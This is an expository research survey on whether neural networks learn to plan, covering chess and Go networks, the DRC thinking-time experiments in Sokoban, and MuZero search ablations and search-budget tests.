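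The model also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Stockfish's data gave every forced checkmate the same score, 100%, so the model's scores did not distinguish a mate in three moves from a mate in five. The model also kept no record of its earlier moves and sometimes switched between winning lines without completing either. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the model's top five moves when all five had a predicted winning chance above 99%. Stockfish helped only in overwhelmingly won positions, so it does not account for the model's strength, but the program that played on Lichess did use some search.

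A feed-forward network that plans would need layers to carry out successive steps. Ruoss and colleagues varied the depth of smaller models while keeping the number of parameters fixed. The models solved 54.7% of the puzzles with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. The jump at eight layers is compatible with some form of internal look-ahead, but many other computations also benefit from depth, and the drop from two layers to four shows that adding layers did not always help.

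A network can play strong chess without search even if it did not learn by copying Stockfish. Leela's value network learned through self-play and had a higher rating than the 270-million-parameter model. Ruoss and colleagues also report that ChessFormer, a newer transformer from the Leela project, outperforms their models at a comparable size and with less computation because of its adaptations for chess.

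### Answers or a procedure

AlphaGo Zero's training makes it especially hard to tell what its network has learned. The search usually picks better moves than the network alone, so training uses the search's choices as targets. In the example with moves A and B, the network gave them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but the search divided its visits roughly 24 to 76. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

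(z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a + k‖θ‖²,

where v is the network's value estimate and z the actual result of the game, p_a is the network's probability for move a and π_a the share that the search gave it. The last term, in which k is a constant, keeps the weights θ small. With natural logarithms, the middle term is about 1.28 for the network's original probabilities and falls to 0.55 if the network matches the search exactly. The improved network then guides the next searches, which produce better targets in turn.

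The formula depends only on the network's outputs, so a network can reduce the error by learning which patterns of stones usually lead the search to prefer B, or by computing, in its layers, some of the replies that made the search prefer B. Success on new positions does not distinguish between these possibilities, because a learned pattern can also apply to positions outside the training data. Ruoss and colleagues infer that their model has absorbed an approximation of Stockfish's algorithm. Their evidence supports an approximation of the algorithm's results, but does not show whether the model reproduces any of its steps.

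The network cannot contain a full copy of the search that trained it. Each simulation in AlphaGo Zero requires a pass through the whole network, and training used 1,600 simulations per move. Without search, the network makes only one pass per move, so any look-ahead inside it must be much shorter or take a different form. Still, one pass through the original AlphaGo's value network estimated a position's outcome nearly as accurately as averaging the results of 100 games played out by the stronger policy network, with one 15,000th of the computation.

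In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues studied a simpler case in which they could remove the steps of a procedure one by one. They cite AlphaGo Zero as an example of internalisation, which they define formally as a change of weights that gives a network the same outputs as a slower procedure in less time, whether or not it follows the same steps. In their main experiments, a transformer had to keep a running total of up to 25 numbers, starting again from zero whenever the total reached a fixed limit. It first learned to write out every intermediate total. The researchers then gradually removed these totals from the training data, until the network had to give the final answer directly.

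Networks with only four layers could learn to do this, so they cannot have been doing one addition per layer. For a fixed number of parameters, wide networks succeeded more consistently than deep ones, but we would expect the opposite if training had taught the networks to do the missing steps in successive layers. As the networks took over more of the steps, their accuracy fell on sequences drawn from a different distribution. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts that work for typical inputs but generalise less well than the written steps.

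Running totals are far simpler than chess or Go, and they have a parallel shortcut that a game may lack. The experiment therefore shows only that a network trained to reproduce a procedure's results may do so without following the procedure. This is not necessarily true of every such network. Researchers who later examined the internals of one of Leela's chess networks found evidence that it represents future moves.

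## The extra-thinking-time test of Guez and colleagues, 2019

Guez and colleagues at DeepMind gave trained networks more time before the first move and counted how many more Sokoban levels the networks solved. They added thinking time rather than ablating search because the networks had no built-in search to switch off.

*Learning to Plan Without a Planner* (Andreas, Stern and Klein, 2016) described an agent with separate phases for thinking and acting. In the thinking phase, a recurrent network received the starting situation several times and produced a set of numbers to guide the later moves. In the acting phase, a shallower network chose each action from those numbers and the current situation. In a maze task, an agent with eight thinking layers and four acting layers scored 68.2. Agents that ran all their layers at every step scored 59.2 with 8 layers and 46.8 with 12. The drop from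 8 layers to 12 suggests that the deeper agent was hard to train, which may explain part of the difference. Andreas and colleagues called the results preliminary. They also trained their agent with the thinking phase built in, whereas Guez and colleagues added thinking time only after training.

### The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM

The 2019 experiment used a network called the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). It starts with an encoder, two convolutional layers that turn a picture of the board into a grid with 32 numbers for each square. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position, so whatever it learns about one corner applies to every corner.

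The encoded board then goes to a stack of D modules. Each is a convolutional LSTM, a recurrent layer that keeps a memory for every square and uses gates to control what enters and leaves it. If c is a module's memory and h its output, the module updates them by

c ← a·c + b·u

h = o·tanh(c).

The gates a, b and o, each between 0 and 1, set how much of the old memory the module keeps, how much of the new content u it adds, and how much it passes on. For each square, the module computes the gates and the new content from the 3-by-3 block around that square in the encoded board, its own previous output and the output of the module below. The lowest module has no module below it, so it receives the previous output of the highest one.

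One pass through all D modules is a tick. Let f stand for a tick, s for the memories and outputs of all the modules, and i_t for the encoded board at step t. The DRC runs N ticks before each action, so its state changes by

s_t = f(f(… f(s_{t−1}, i_t) …, i_t), i_t), with f applied N times.

Each module has its own weights and uses the same ones at every tick. After the last tick, a network with 256 hidden units combines the top module's output with the encoded board and produces the policy and value estimate. The state s_t then carries over to the next step.

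Guez and colleagues mostly used DRC(3,3), which has three modules and three ticks:

s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t).

The DRC applies a module nine times per step, using only three sets of weights. Each application draws on neighbouring squares, so detailed information about one square can spread roughly nine squares in a step. That is about the width of the board, but a route that winds around walls may be longer. The network also has a faster channel, which gives every module the average and largest values from across the board but not their positions. Guez and colleagues found that a DRC without this channel learned more slowly but eventually performed just as well.

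Nothing in this design is specific to planning. The DRC has no search tree, no supplied model of the game and no place reserved for a sequence of moves. Training does not show it any plans either. After an action a_t, the training algorithm changes the weights in proportion to

(g_t − v_t) ∇ log π(a_t),

where g_t is an estimate of the total reward that followed, v_t is the network's own prediction of it, and π(a_t) is the probability the network gave the action. The last part, ∇ log π(a_t), is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. An action that turns out better than predicted therefore becomes more probable, and one that turns out worse becomes less so. Training works on stretches of 20 steps at a time, so it can also reinforce the habit of storing something now that improves a move several steps later.

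Guez and colleagues compared different ways of arranging nine module applications. DRC(1,9), which repeats one module nine times, did less well than DRC(3,3). DRC(9,1), which runs nine different modules once each, learned more slowly at first but performed about as well as DRC(3,3) in the end. When they trained both on harder levels, DRC(9,1) solved 94% and DRC(3,3) solved 91.5%. Good play therefore does not depend on repeating the same layers within a step, although DRC(9,1) still carries its state from one step to the next. Repeated layers remain in use in this field. *Looped Actor* (2026) applies one shared block repeatedly before each action and lists the DRC as a closely related approach.

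### Generalisation and learning from few levels

The first of Guez and colleagues' three criteria was generalisation to new situations. To test it, they trained networks on 900,000 Sokoban levels and evaluated them on new levels. They called these ordinary levels "unfiltered" to distinguish them from harder sets. Several of the rival networks had a structure that imitates a planning method.

| Network | Built-in planning structure | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
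|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | None | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep feed-forward network | None | 14% | 96% |
| Simpler convolutional network | None | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulated futures from a learned model | 21% | 84% |
| Fully connected LSTM(3,3) | None | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Layers arranged as a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| Value Iteration Network | Repeated updates of a map of values | 12% | 56% |

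The original reported result for I2A was 90%, with a pretrained model and an unlimited supply of new levels, but that would not change its place in the table. Built-in structure did help in a simpler task, finding a path across a grid with obstacles. After a million steps, the Value Iteration Network solved 80% of these grids and the DRC solved 30%. After ten million, the Value Iteration Network solved 97% and the DRC solved 99%.

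Another of Guez and colleagues' results makes the 99% look like weaker evidence of planning. To create a set of harder levels, they trained a DRC(1,1), which has one module and one tick, and erased its state after every step. This network could not continue any computation from one move to the next, yet it solved about 95% of ordinary levels. Most ordinary levels evidently require little computation before each move, and an agent can solve them without preparing a long plan.

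Guez and colleagues also tested networks on levels with up to seven boxes after training them on levels with four. With seven boxes, DRC(3,3)'s performance fell by 3.5% and DRC(1,1)'s by 18.5%. I2A had lost 34% in the same kind of test. The networks could not have solved the seven-box levels by memorising layouts, since no training level had seven boxes. They could still have used learned associations, because a rule such as "never push a box into a corner" works for any number of boxes.

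To test the second criterion, learning from limited data, Guez and colleagues trained networks on only 10,000 levels and compared the share of those levels each network solved with the share of new levels it solved. The gap was 6.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 for DRC(1,1). The larger network had the smaller gap, even though it has more room to memorise its training levels. With only 1,000 training levels, the networks did worse even on those levels. Guez and colleagues suggest that a varied collection contains enough easy levels for a network to progress gradually to the harder ones.

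"Limited data" here means few different levels, which the networks replayed many times. DRC(3,3) has about 300,000 more parameters than DRC(1,1) and also runs for more ticks, so its advantage could come from a richer description of the board, longer computation or both. The thinking-time test avoids this problem by comparing each network with itself.

### Forcing the network to wait

Guez and colleagues took networks that had finished training on ordinary levels. The test then went as follows.

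1. Freeze the weights, so that the network can no longer learn.
2. Show it the starting position of a level it has not trained on.
3. For the first k steps, ignore the action it chooses and substitute a no-op, an action that has no effect on the game. Let the network update its state as usual.
4. After these k thinking steps, let it play normally, and record whether it solves the level.
5. Repeat this for the same levels with different values of k, from 0 to 10.

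The board stays the same during thinking steps, so they give the network more ticks but no new information about the level. With k thinking steps, a DRC that runs N ticks per step completes (k + 1)N ticks before its first real move. For DRC(3,3), this is 3 ticks without thinking steps and 33 with ten.

Guez and colleagues ran the test on medium-difficulty levels, chosen because the DRC(1,1) without memory failed them in ten attempts. Harder levels are necessary because a network that solves 99% of ordinary ones can improve by at most one percentage point. The result does not apply to Sokoban in general, because the selection removed most of the levels that a network can solve with one tick per move and left those on which further computation is more likely to matter.

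Five DRC networks each played the same 5,000 levels and solved about 5% more of them when given thinking steps. A fully connected LSTM, which had no grid of squares and compressed the whole board into 200 numbers, did not improve.

The LSTM is a useful control because it is also recurrent and the same forced wait did not help it, so waiting does not help every network with a memory. But it is not a close match for the DRC. It had a single module and a single tick, and even the larger LSTM in the table above solved only 74% of ordinary levels. A network that plays this poorly might have no promising partial solution for further computation to improve.

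The gain is modest compared with what an explicit search can achieve given much more time. On the hardest set of levels, DRC(9,1) solved 80% in less than 48 minutes of testing. A tree search that used a DRC(1,1) to suggest moves solved 94%, but took 10 hours. The search used a weaker network, so its advantage must come from the search itself.

Training also gave the networks little reason to use this extra time on their own. This version of Sokoban had five actions, apparently the four moves and a no-op, so the networks could have chosen to wait. But with a discount factor of 0.97, waiting ten steps reduces the value of all later rewards by 26%. The finished network fails only 1% of the ordinary levels used in training, so waiting could hardly improve its results there enough to make up for that loss. So it is not surprising that forced thinking steps can improve a fully trained network.

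### How large the gain is, and how certain

Let S(k) be the share of levels that a network solves after k thinking steps. The thinking-time effect is

E(k) = S(k) − S(0).

A network plays the same levels in both conditions, so the levels on which the result changes determine the effect. Let g be the share of levels that it solves only with thinking steps and l the share that it solves only without them. Then E = g − l, and for n levels the standard error, the typical size of the error from testing a limited sample, is

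√((g + l − (g − l)²) / n).

Guez and colleagues state only the overall gain. For realistic values of g and l, we can turn to a replication by Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, which found 6.87% of medium levels gained and 2.23% lost after six thinking steps. With those shares and 5,000 levels,

E = 0.0687 − 0.0223 = 0.0464

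standard error = √((0.0910 − 0.0022) / 5,000) ≈ 0.0042.

The gain of 4.6 percentage points is about 11 times its standard error, with a 95% interval of about 3.8 to 5.5 points. Even a difference of five standard errors would occur by chance less than once in a million tests, according to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), a guide to statistics for testing language models.

If the two conditions had used different sets of 5,000 levels, with success rates near 80%, the standard error would have been about 0.8 points, almost twice the paired figure, because differences in difficulty between levels would not have cancelled out. For this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the paired calculation wherever practicable. With only 1,000 levels, the paired standard error would be about 0.9 points, still small enough to detect a gain of this size. Bush and colleagues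 used sets of 1,000 medium and hard levels to check their own DRC and found that it also did better with thinking steps.

This calculation accounts for the choice of levels but not for differences between training runs. Two networks with the same design can behave differently after training, and testing one of them on more levels would not show how much the effect varies between networks. Testing five networks partly addresses this. If their gains had a standard deviation of one percentage point, the standard error of the average would be 1/√5, or about 0.45 points, regardless of how many levels each network had played.

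The sampling error can also make the best value of k look slightly better than it is, because an experimenter who tries ten values and reports the highest result will tend to pick one that benefited from luck. With 5,000 levels, this could explain only a fraction of a gain of about five points, but it could matter in a small study with a weak effect.

### What the gain supports

Guez and colleagues concluded that the DRC had learned a strategy that it computes and refines "through a series of identical steps". This fits the experiment closely, because the weights and the input stay the same during the wait, so any improvement must come from how the repeated ticks change the network's state. They also concluded more broadly, from all their results, that these networks learn an algorithm for approximate planning suited to the game.

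Guez and colleagues objected in principle to defining planning by its mechanism, but they also had a practical reason to avoid it. They wanted to give a general-purpose network enough capacity to develop its own procedure. Such a network has no built-in planning module, so a definition by mechanism would have required them to find the procedure in the activations or weights. Researchers only began to do that for the DRC several years later.

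The gain from extra thinking time does not on its own show that the network plans, because some other repeated computation could also improve its answers. It is evidence against the simplest reactive account, in which the network recognises the position and reaches its best answer within the usual three ticks.

Guez and colleagues also suggested that the DRC spreads its planning over many steps of the game, and more recent work on similar networks supports this. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared Sokoban agents that carry their state from step to step with agents that do not, and those that carried it performed better in every setting. A four-layer agent initially had more complete plans than a two-layer one, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few steps. If an agent can finish a plan while moving, thinking steps should help most when an early move could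 make the level unsolvable, as the first push can in Sokoban.

### Which networks and games allow the test

The test requires a network that can use extra time. A feed-forward network keeps no state, so it computes the same answer every time it sees the same board. The ResNet in the table solved 96% of ordinary levels, but the test cannot show whether it plans. It might carry out several steps of a plan within its layers, but an experimenter cannot give it more steps without changing the network.

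The test also requires an environment that doesn't change during the extra thinking time. A Sokoban board stays the same until the player moves, so a no-op only uses up time. In MiniPacman, another game in the 2019 experiments, ghosts keep moving while the player stands still. A pause there may be fatal, so a network that did worse after a pause might still have planned better during it. The experimenter could instead stop the game and run the network for more ticks on a single frame. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues did something similar in Sokoban, showing the network the first observation repeatedly instead of forcing it to take a no-op.

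## Hamrick and colleagues on search before acting, and how the tests compare

A thinking step gives a recurrent network more passes through its own layers. MuZero has an explicit search, so an experimenter can give it more time by raising the number of simulations it runs before each move. Hamrick and colleagues did this in a study that appeared in 2020 and was published in 2021. They also switched the search off during parts of training and testing to find out where it helped. We know MuZero plans because programmers wrote its search, so its response to extra time helps us interpret the same kind of test on networks whose workings nobody knows.

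The study covered eight tasks. Five were games: the maze game Minipacman, the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, Sokoban, and Go on a 9-by-9 board. The other three involved controlling simulated bodies. Acrobot, a two-part pendulum, has to swing up and balance, Cheetah has to run, and Humanoid has to stand. MuZero ran 10 simulations per move in Minipacman, 25 in Sokoban, 150 in Go and 50 in the rest.

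### Search in training and search in play

MuZero uses search to produce training targets, to choose moves in training games, and to choose moves when playing after training. The moves in training games determine which situations the network learns from. Hamrick and colleagues separated these three uses with five variants of MuZero.

| Variant | Search for training targets | Search to choose training moves | Search to choose test moves | Median score |
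|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One move ahead | No | No | 46.7% |
| Learn | Full | No | No | 68.5% |
| Data | One move ahead | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Full | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Learn+Data+Eval, the ordinary MuZero | Full | Yes | Yes | 100% |

On this scale, an untrained network scores 0% and ordinary MuZero scores 100% on the same task. Search during training accounts for about 44 of the 53 points between the first variant and the last. One-Step still uses the model to look one move ahead when it computes targets, so it is not a model-free agent.

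The medians hide large differences between tasks, listed here from the largest loss without search at test time to the smallest, in rounded figures.

| Task | Learn+Data | Data | Learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 33% | 28% | 0% |
| 9-by-9 Go | 56% | 35% | 49% |
| Humanoid | 88% | 86% | 77% |
| Sokoban | 88% | 0% | 69% |
| Ms. Pacman | 93% | 58% | 46% |
| Cheetah | 95% | 76% | 89% |
| Minipacman | 97% | 105% | 68% |
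| Hero | 100% | 109% | 92% |

The Learn+Data variant trains exactly like the full MuZero but is tested without search, so its column shows the result of an ordinary search ablation. Its score is a third of the full MuZero's on Acrobot and little more than half on Go, but about 88% or more on the other six tasks. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that only Acrobot and Go benefited strongly from search at test time.

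Even when Hamrick and colleagues limited the search to a depth of two moves during training, the policy became reasonably strong in Sokoban and Go, although deeper trees improved it in both games. In Minipacman, deeper trees made the policy worse.

MuZero's model does not predict what the board or screen will look like. To see whether search would matter more with a more detailed model of the environment, Hamrick and colleagues trained some of the variants again on five of the tasks, this time requiring the model to reconstruct future observations too. Early learning was usually faster, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

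### More simulations than in training

To test the effect of extra computation, Hamrick and colleagues took fully trained agents and changed only the number of simulations per move, up to 625. Depending on the task, this maximum was 12.5 to 62.5 times the number used in training. They left out Go, where Schrittwieser and colleagues had already found that MuZero improved with more search. Across the other seven tasks, agents with their usual search scored 7.4 percentage points higher than agents with none. With 625 simulations, the typical agent scored 4.7 points below its usual level.

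Scores on Acrobot and Sokoban improved with more simulations. The rank correlations between the number of simulations and the score were 0.77 and 0.72, where 1 would mean that more simulations always went with a higher score. Scores on Minipacman got worse, with a correlation of −0.39. The other four tasks showed no reliable trend.

Hamrick and colleagues suggest that errors in the learned model may have caused the overall drop. Each simulated move starts from a state the model predicted, so small errors can accumulate along a line of play.

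These results are relevant to Guez and colleagues' third criterion, that an effective planner should do better with more thinking time. MuZero was planning in all seven tasks, but its scores alone would provide evidence of planning in only two, no clear evidence in four, and apparent evidence against it in Minipacman. A network that fails to improve with extra time may therefore still plan, perhaps with a poor model or on a task where a short search is enough.

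### A perfect model and a search that ignores the policy

To see how much the model's errors mattered, Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the environment's own simulator. Scores then tended to rise with the number of simulations in every task except Hero. But the median improvement over the usual agent was only about 2 percentage points with 25, 125 or 625 simulations. In Ms. Pacman, however, the score more than doubled with 625 simulations. Part of that gain may come from the simulator tracking when the ghosts will stop being edible, which a player cannot see.

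Hamrick and colleagues then switched to breadth-first search, which examines every move at one depth before going deeper. Their version ignored the policy's probabilities and chose the move with the highest value found. Performance collapsed with any amount of this search, even with the perfect simulator. With the simulator, the value network was the only learned part still in use, so the problem had to be in its estimates or in how the search used them.

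In Sokoban, the player has five possible actions, so a breadth-first search with five simulations tries each action once and picks the one whose resulting position has the highest estimated value. This worked much worse than following the policy with no search. Hamrick and colleagues explain that the value network is more likely to make large errors about moves the policy rarely chooses, since training seldom visits the resulting positions.

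A simple calculation shows how such errors can overwhelm a good policy. Suppose the policy's usual move is the best one, worth 0.5 more than each of the four alternatives. The network estimates the usual move exactly, but its estimates for the alternatives have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each alternative then looks worse than the usual move with a probability of about 0.69. The chance that all four look worse is

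0.69⁴ ≈ 0.23,

so a search that picks the highest estimate chooses a wrong move 77% of the time. The errors are not biased for any single move. The bias comes from taking the maximum, which favours whichever alternative the network has overestimated most. MuZero's usual tree search limits this problem because it spends few simulations on moves the policy considers unlikely, and because it averages values instead of taking the highest.

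Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, found the same problem in Atari agents that had learned without search. When they added an exhaustive search of up to four moves, using an exact emulator, scores often fell, sometimes to the level of random play. In one Breakout example, the ball is dropping and the player should move left. The agent rates that move highest in the current frame. But when the search looks one move ahead, the position reached by going left has the lowest estimated value, so the search goes right. The low estimate is accurate, because the player is about to lose the game, but the estimates for the less familiar positions are too high.

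Hallak and colleagues then subtracted a penalty from the values of branches that began with a move the original agent would not have chosen. The size of the penalty depended on how uncertain the value estimates were. With this correction, scores improved as the search went deeper, and in several games they more than doubled. The researchers tuned the penalty's strength to get the best results, so the reported gains are somewhat optimistic. Still, the same search could harm or help the same trained agent, depending on how the search treated unreliable values.

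### New mazes

Hamrick and colleagues tested whether planning helps an agent in unfamiliar situations by training Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then placing them in new ones. When the agents planned with the learned model, performance rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. Planning with the simulator gave larger gains, especially to agents that had trained on few mazes, but performance levelled off well below that of agents trained directly on the new kind of maze, and by 3,125 simulations it had begun to fall.

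The simulator predicts each move correctly, so Hamrick and colleagues attribute this later decline to errors in the value estimates and the policy. A planner can therefore fail on a new level even when it correctly predicts the consequences of its moves, because it may misjudge how good those consequences are. This makes poor performance on new levels weak evidence against planning.

### The 2026 result on harmful search

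Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared two systems for controlling simulated robots, TD-MPC2 and MR.Q. TD-MPC2 searches three steps ahead before it acts. MR.Q learns a similar model but uses it only to form better internal representations, and acts without searching. Chang and colleagues added TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2.

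The two models were about equally accurate, but search affected them very differently. On 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, search made MR.Q worse on all of them and TD-MPC2 better on 11. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, search lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234. Yet on that task MR.Q more accurately predicted the total reward of a course of action, which search is meant to maximise. Its average error was about 4, compared with 41 for TD-MPC2.

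Chang and colleagues trace the harm to a mismatch in training. The search chose the actions from which the agent learned, but the value network learned to predict what would happen if the policy acted alone. It therefore had to evaluate actions for which it had little experience, and it tended to overestimate them. Their remedy was to train ten value networks and use the lowest estimate:

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ min_i Q_i(s′, π(s′)).

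Here s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the policy's action there. An unfamiliar action now looks good only if all ten networks rate it highly. On a set of robot tasks called Gym, MR.Q scored 1.46 without search, 0.67 with search, and 1.54 with search and this correction. On the Control Suite, the correction raised the score with search from 0.65 to 0.81, still slightly below the 0.84 that MR.Q reached without search.

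Unlike in the test with 625 simulations, the search in this experiment ran throughout training, so some of the harm may come from what the agents learned rather than how they chose their final actions. Hallak and colleagues added search only after training, so their results show more directly that search can worsen a trained agent's decisions.

Chang and colleagues also give a theoretical example in which search fails even though both the model and the values are perfect. An agent has to take the one correct action at every step along a chain, and any other action leads to a dead end. The search samples m random sequences of n actions, with A actions available at each step. The probability that at least one sequence avoids the dead end is

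1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)^m.

With 10 actions and 1,000 random samples, the chance of finding the right sequence is 63% if it is three actions long, but about one in 10 million if it is ten. An agent that looked one step ahead and followed the perfect values would always choose the right action. The example applies to unguided random search. MuZero's policy steers its search towards promising moves, although a poor policy could steer it away from the right one.

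### An agent that chooses how much to search

A fixed number of simulations may be too many for an easy decision and too few for a hard one. In *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to choose the number itself. The agent could fire a spaceship's thrusters once, and the ship had to reach a target after 11 time steps while the gravity of up to five planets bent its path. A controller proposed a thrust, a model predicted where the ship would end up, and the controller used the prediction to revise its proposal. After each simulation, a separate network called the manager decided whether to run another, up to a limit of ten, or fire the thrusters.

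The researchers first trained agents with fixed numbers of imagined trials. With five planets, an agent that acted at once had an average error of 0.583. Imagined trials reduced this to 0.068 with an exact simulator, 0.117 with a good learned model and 0.375 with a poor one. In scenes with one or two planets, extra trials mostly stopped helping after two or three, whereas agents needed at least five to eight in scenes with four or five planets.

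The manager was penalized for every trial and learned to run more of them in harder scenes. Its median total loss, which combined the error and the trial penalties, was 11% lower than that of the best fixed number of trials with the good learned model, and 15% lower with the exact simulator. It also did better when the penalty per trial was almost zero, which suggests some advantage in stopping once the agent has a good solution.

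Here even a poor model helped, whereas extra simulations often did not help MuZero. One likely reason is that the spaceship's controller had learned to use several imagined trials, while MuZero had never trained with 625 simulations. The tasks also differ greatly, since the spaceship makes only one decision. The DRC is an intermediate case. It never trained with forced waits, but it carried its state through many steps of each level, so it had at least learned to use the results of earlier ticks.

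### What the three tests measure

Hamrick and colleagues varied MuZero's explicit search, which is built around a neural network. The forced-step test is for networks without such a search, and it varies how long the network's own repeated layers run. Both tests add computation before a move, but we know in advance that the added computation is planning only in MuZero's case.

| Test | What the experimenter varies | Access needed | If performance changes as expected | If it does not |
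|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search ablation, as with AlphaGo | Whether the explicit search runs | The program's code, so that the network can choose moves alone | A large loss means that the search adds strength the network lacks. The network may still look ahead by itself. | A small loss may mean that the network has absorbed the search's results, that the task needs little planning, or that the search was poor. |
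| Search budget, as with MuZero | The number of simulations per move | The search settings; replacing the model also requires a simulator | Improvement means that the search makes good use of more time. It does not show planning inside the network. | The usual budget may be enough, or errors in the model or values may cancel the benefit of more search. |
| Forced thinking steps, as with the DRC | The number of ticks before the first real move | A recurrent network whose actions can be overridden, and an environment that waits | Improvement means that the network's own repeated computation leads to better moves. Planning is one possible explanation. | The network may be reactive, may already have finished its plan, or may be unable to use longer computation. |

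### Sokoban under all three tests

In the ablation, the full MuZero solved 97% of Sokoban levels with 25 simulations per move. Without search at test time, it solved 85%, so search contributed 12 percentage points. MuZero chose its moves at random according to the policy's probabilities, so an occasional unlikely push may have ruined some levels that the policy would have solved by always taking its most probable move.

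When Hamrick and colleagues increased the budget beyond 25 simulations, performance improved slightly. The agents in this test already solved 96% of the levels, so they could gain at most four percentage points. With the perfect simulator, the correlation between budget and performance rose from 0.72 to 0.95, so errors in the learned model probably made the search slightly less effective even in Sokoban.

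In the forced-step test, DRC networks, which have no explicit search, solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels when given extra thinking time. We can't use this figure and MuZero's 12 points to judge which kind of computation is more useful, because the networks, training and levels all differed.

The two kinds of agent are more alike than their results suggest, because Hamrick and colleagues built MuZero's model for Sokoban from a DRC with three modules and one tick. The DRC predicts the next internal state after a given move. A feed-forward encoder first turns the board into an internal state, and the policy can choose a move directly from that state. With the search switched off, the agent therefore chooses its move without using the DRC. The 85% comes from a network that computes its move in a single pass, and the ablation cannot show whether that pass contains any look-ahead.

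We can also compare the amounts of computation. With 25 simulations, MuZero applies its DRC's modules 75 times before each move:

25 simulations × 3 modules = 75.

A DRC(3,3) with ten thinking steps applies its modules 99 times before its first move, three in each of 33 ticks.

This comparison is rough because the modules may differ in size, and MuZero repeats its search at every move while the DRC waits only once. But it shows that similar amounts of computation by similar components can differ greatly as evidence of planning. MuZero's code gives the model a particular move and uses the output as a prediction of what follows, whereas training determined what the DRC does in each tick, and the test result does not reveal what that is.

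Taufeeque and colleagues examined levels that their DRC solved with six thinking steps but failed without any. With more thinking steps, the network avoided greedy moves and earned a larger return later. In a level where pushing the nearest box onto a target blocks a corridor, this would mean giving up the immediate reward to keep the level solvable. An explicit search should correct the same kind of mistake, as long as it looks far enough ahead or its value network recognises that the corridor is blocked.

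An experimenter could compare the two forms of computation more directly by placing an explicit search around a single DRC and testing it with neither extra thinking steps nor search, with each alone, and with both. If the thinking steps and the search mostly correct the same mistakes, their combined gain should be well below the sum of their separate gains. The levels would have to be hard enough that neither method alone solves nearly all of them, since otherwise the combined gain would fall below that sum whatever the network computes.

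## How more computation can help without planning

In 2024 FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, announced the replication by Garriga-Alonso and colleagues in a post called *Pacing outside the box*. The researchers called the DRC a mesa-optimiser and its gain from thinking time "highly suggestive of planning". A commenter asked for evidence that the network used the extra steps to look ahead, since it might instead be extracting more complex features of the current board, as a deeper feed-forward network would. In that case, the commenter pointed out, the DRC would not be a mesa-optimiser as Hubinger and colleagues define the term.

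None of the other six comments answers the question. One suggests lengthening a corridor, which would add moves to the solution without changing the strategy. Someone offers in a reply to run such a level, but the thread contains no result.

### Features of the present board

In the two-box level, the first push is a mistake because the nearer target lies in the mouth of a corridor that still contains a box and an empty target. This pattern is visible on the current board, and a network could detect it in stages. Early layers might mark squares with walls on opposite sides, later layers might join those squares into a corridor, and further layers might mark whether the corridor still has an empty target. Suppose this detection takes 15 layer applications. DRC(3,3) makes only nine before its first move, but one thinking step raises the number to 18. The network would then avoid the push and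 solve the level without representing any future moves. The gain would appear mainly on harder levels, because simple levels need only simple features.

While the board stays the same, DRC(3,3) is equivalent to a deeper feed-forward network that repeats the same three sets of weights in turn. This equivalence doesn't rule out planning, because a feed-forward network could also use successive layers to work out successive moves. The question is whether the layers represent the board as it is or as it will become. Evidence from inside the network addresses this more directly. For example, Taufeeque and colleagues found activations in a Sokoban network that store where boxes will go.

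### A memory that needs time to settle

Waiting could also help for a reason that has little to do with the difficulty of the level. A recurrent network starts each level with its memory at a fixed value and may need several ticks to move away from it. The DRC updates each memory by c ← a·c + b·u. Suppose that a stays at 0.9, b·u stays at 0.1 and c starts at 0. After n ticks,

c = 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

The memory reaches 27% of its final value in the three ticks before a normal first move, and 97% in the 33 ticks available with ten thinking steps. Most moves in training come later in a level, when memories like this one have had time to build up, so the layers that choose the action may work less well at the start. If so, even a reactive network would choose better first moves after a pause, which matters because one bad push can lose a Sokoban level.

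Settling may not explain the whole gain. The network's memory also began every training level at its starting value, so the network had plenty of practice choosing first moves from there. The fully connected LSTM that Guez and colleagues tested also had a memory to settle, but waiting did not help it.

FAR AI also gave the DRC thinking steps in the middle of levels. The DRC sometimes moves in a cycle, returning the board to an earlier state. When the researchers made it think for N steps instead of starting an N-step cycle, 82% of these cycles disappeared. The DRC therefore seems to use extra ticks even long after its memory has left its starting value. However, each push changes the board, so the memory may have to settle again many times in a level. The 82% figure also doesn't measure how many more levels the DRC solved.

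### A signal along a corridor

Some features need many layers only because the relevant squares are far apart. Suppose the network has to carry a signal 27 squares along a winding corridor to find out whether the player can reach a box. At nine squares per step, DRC(3,3) needs

27 / 9 = 3 steps.

Without thinking steps, the signal has covered a third of the corridor when the network makes its first real move, and two thinking steps give it just enough time to cover the rest.

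The real number may be smaller, because signals can move diagonally or start at both ends and meet in the middle. The DRC's faster channel does not indicate which squares connect.

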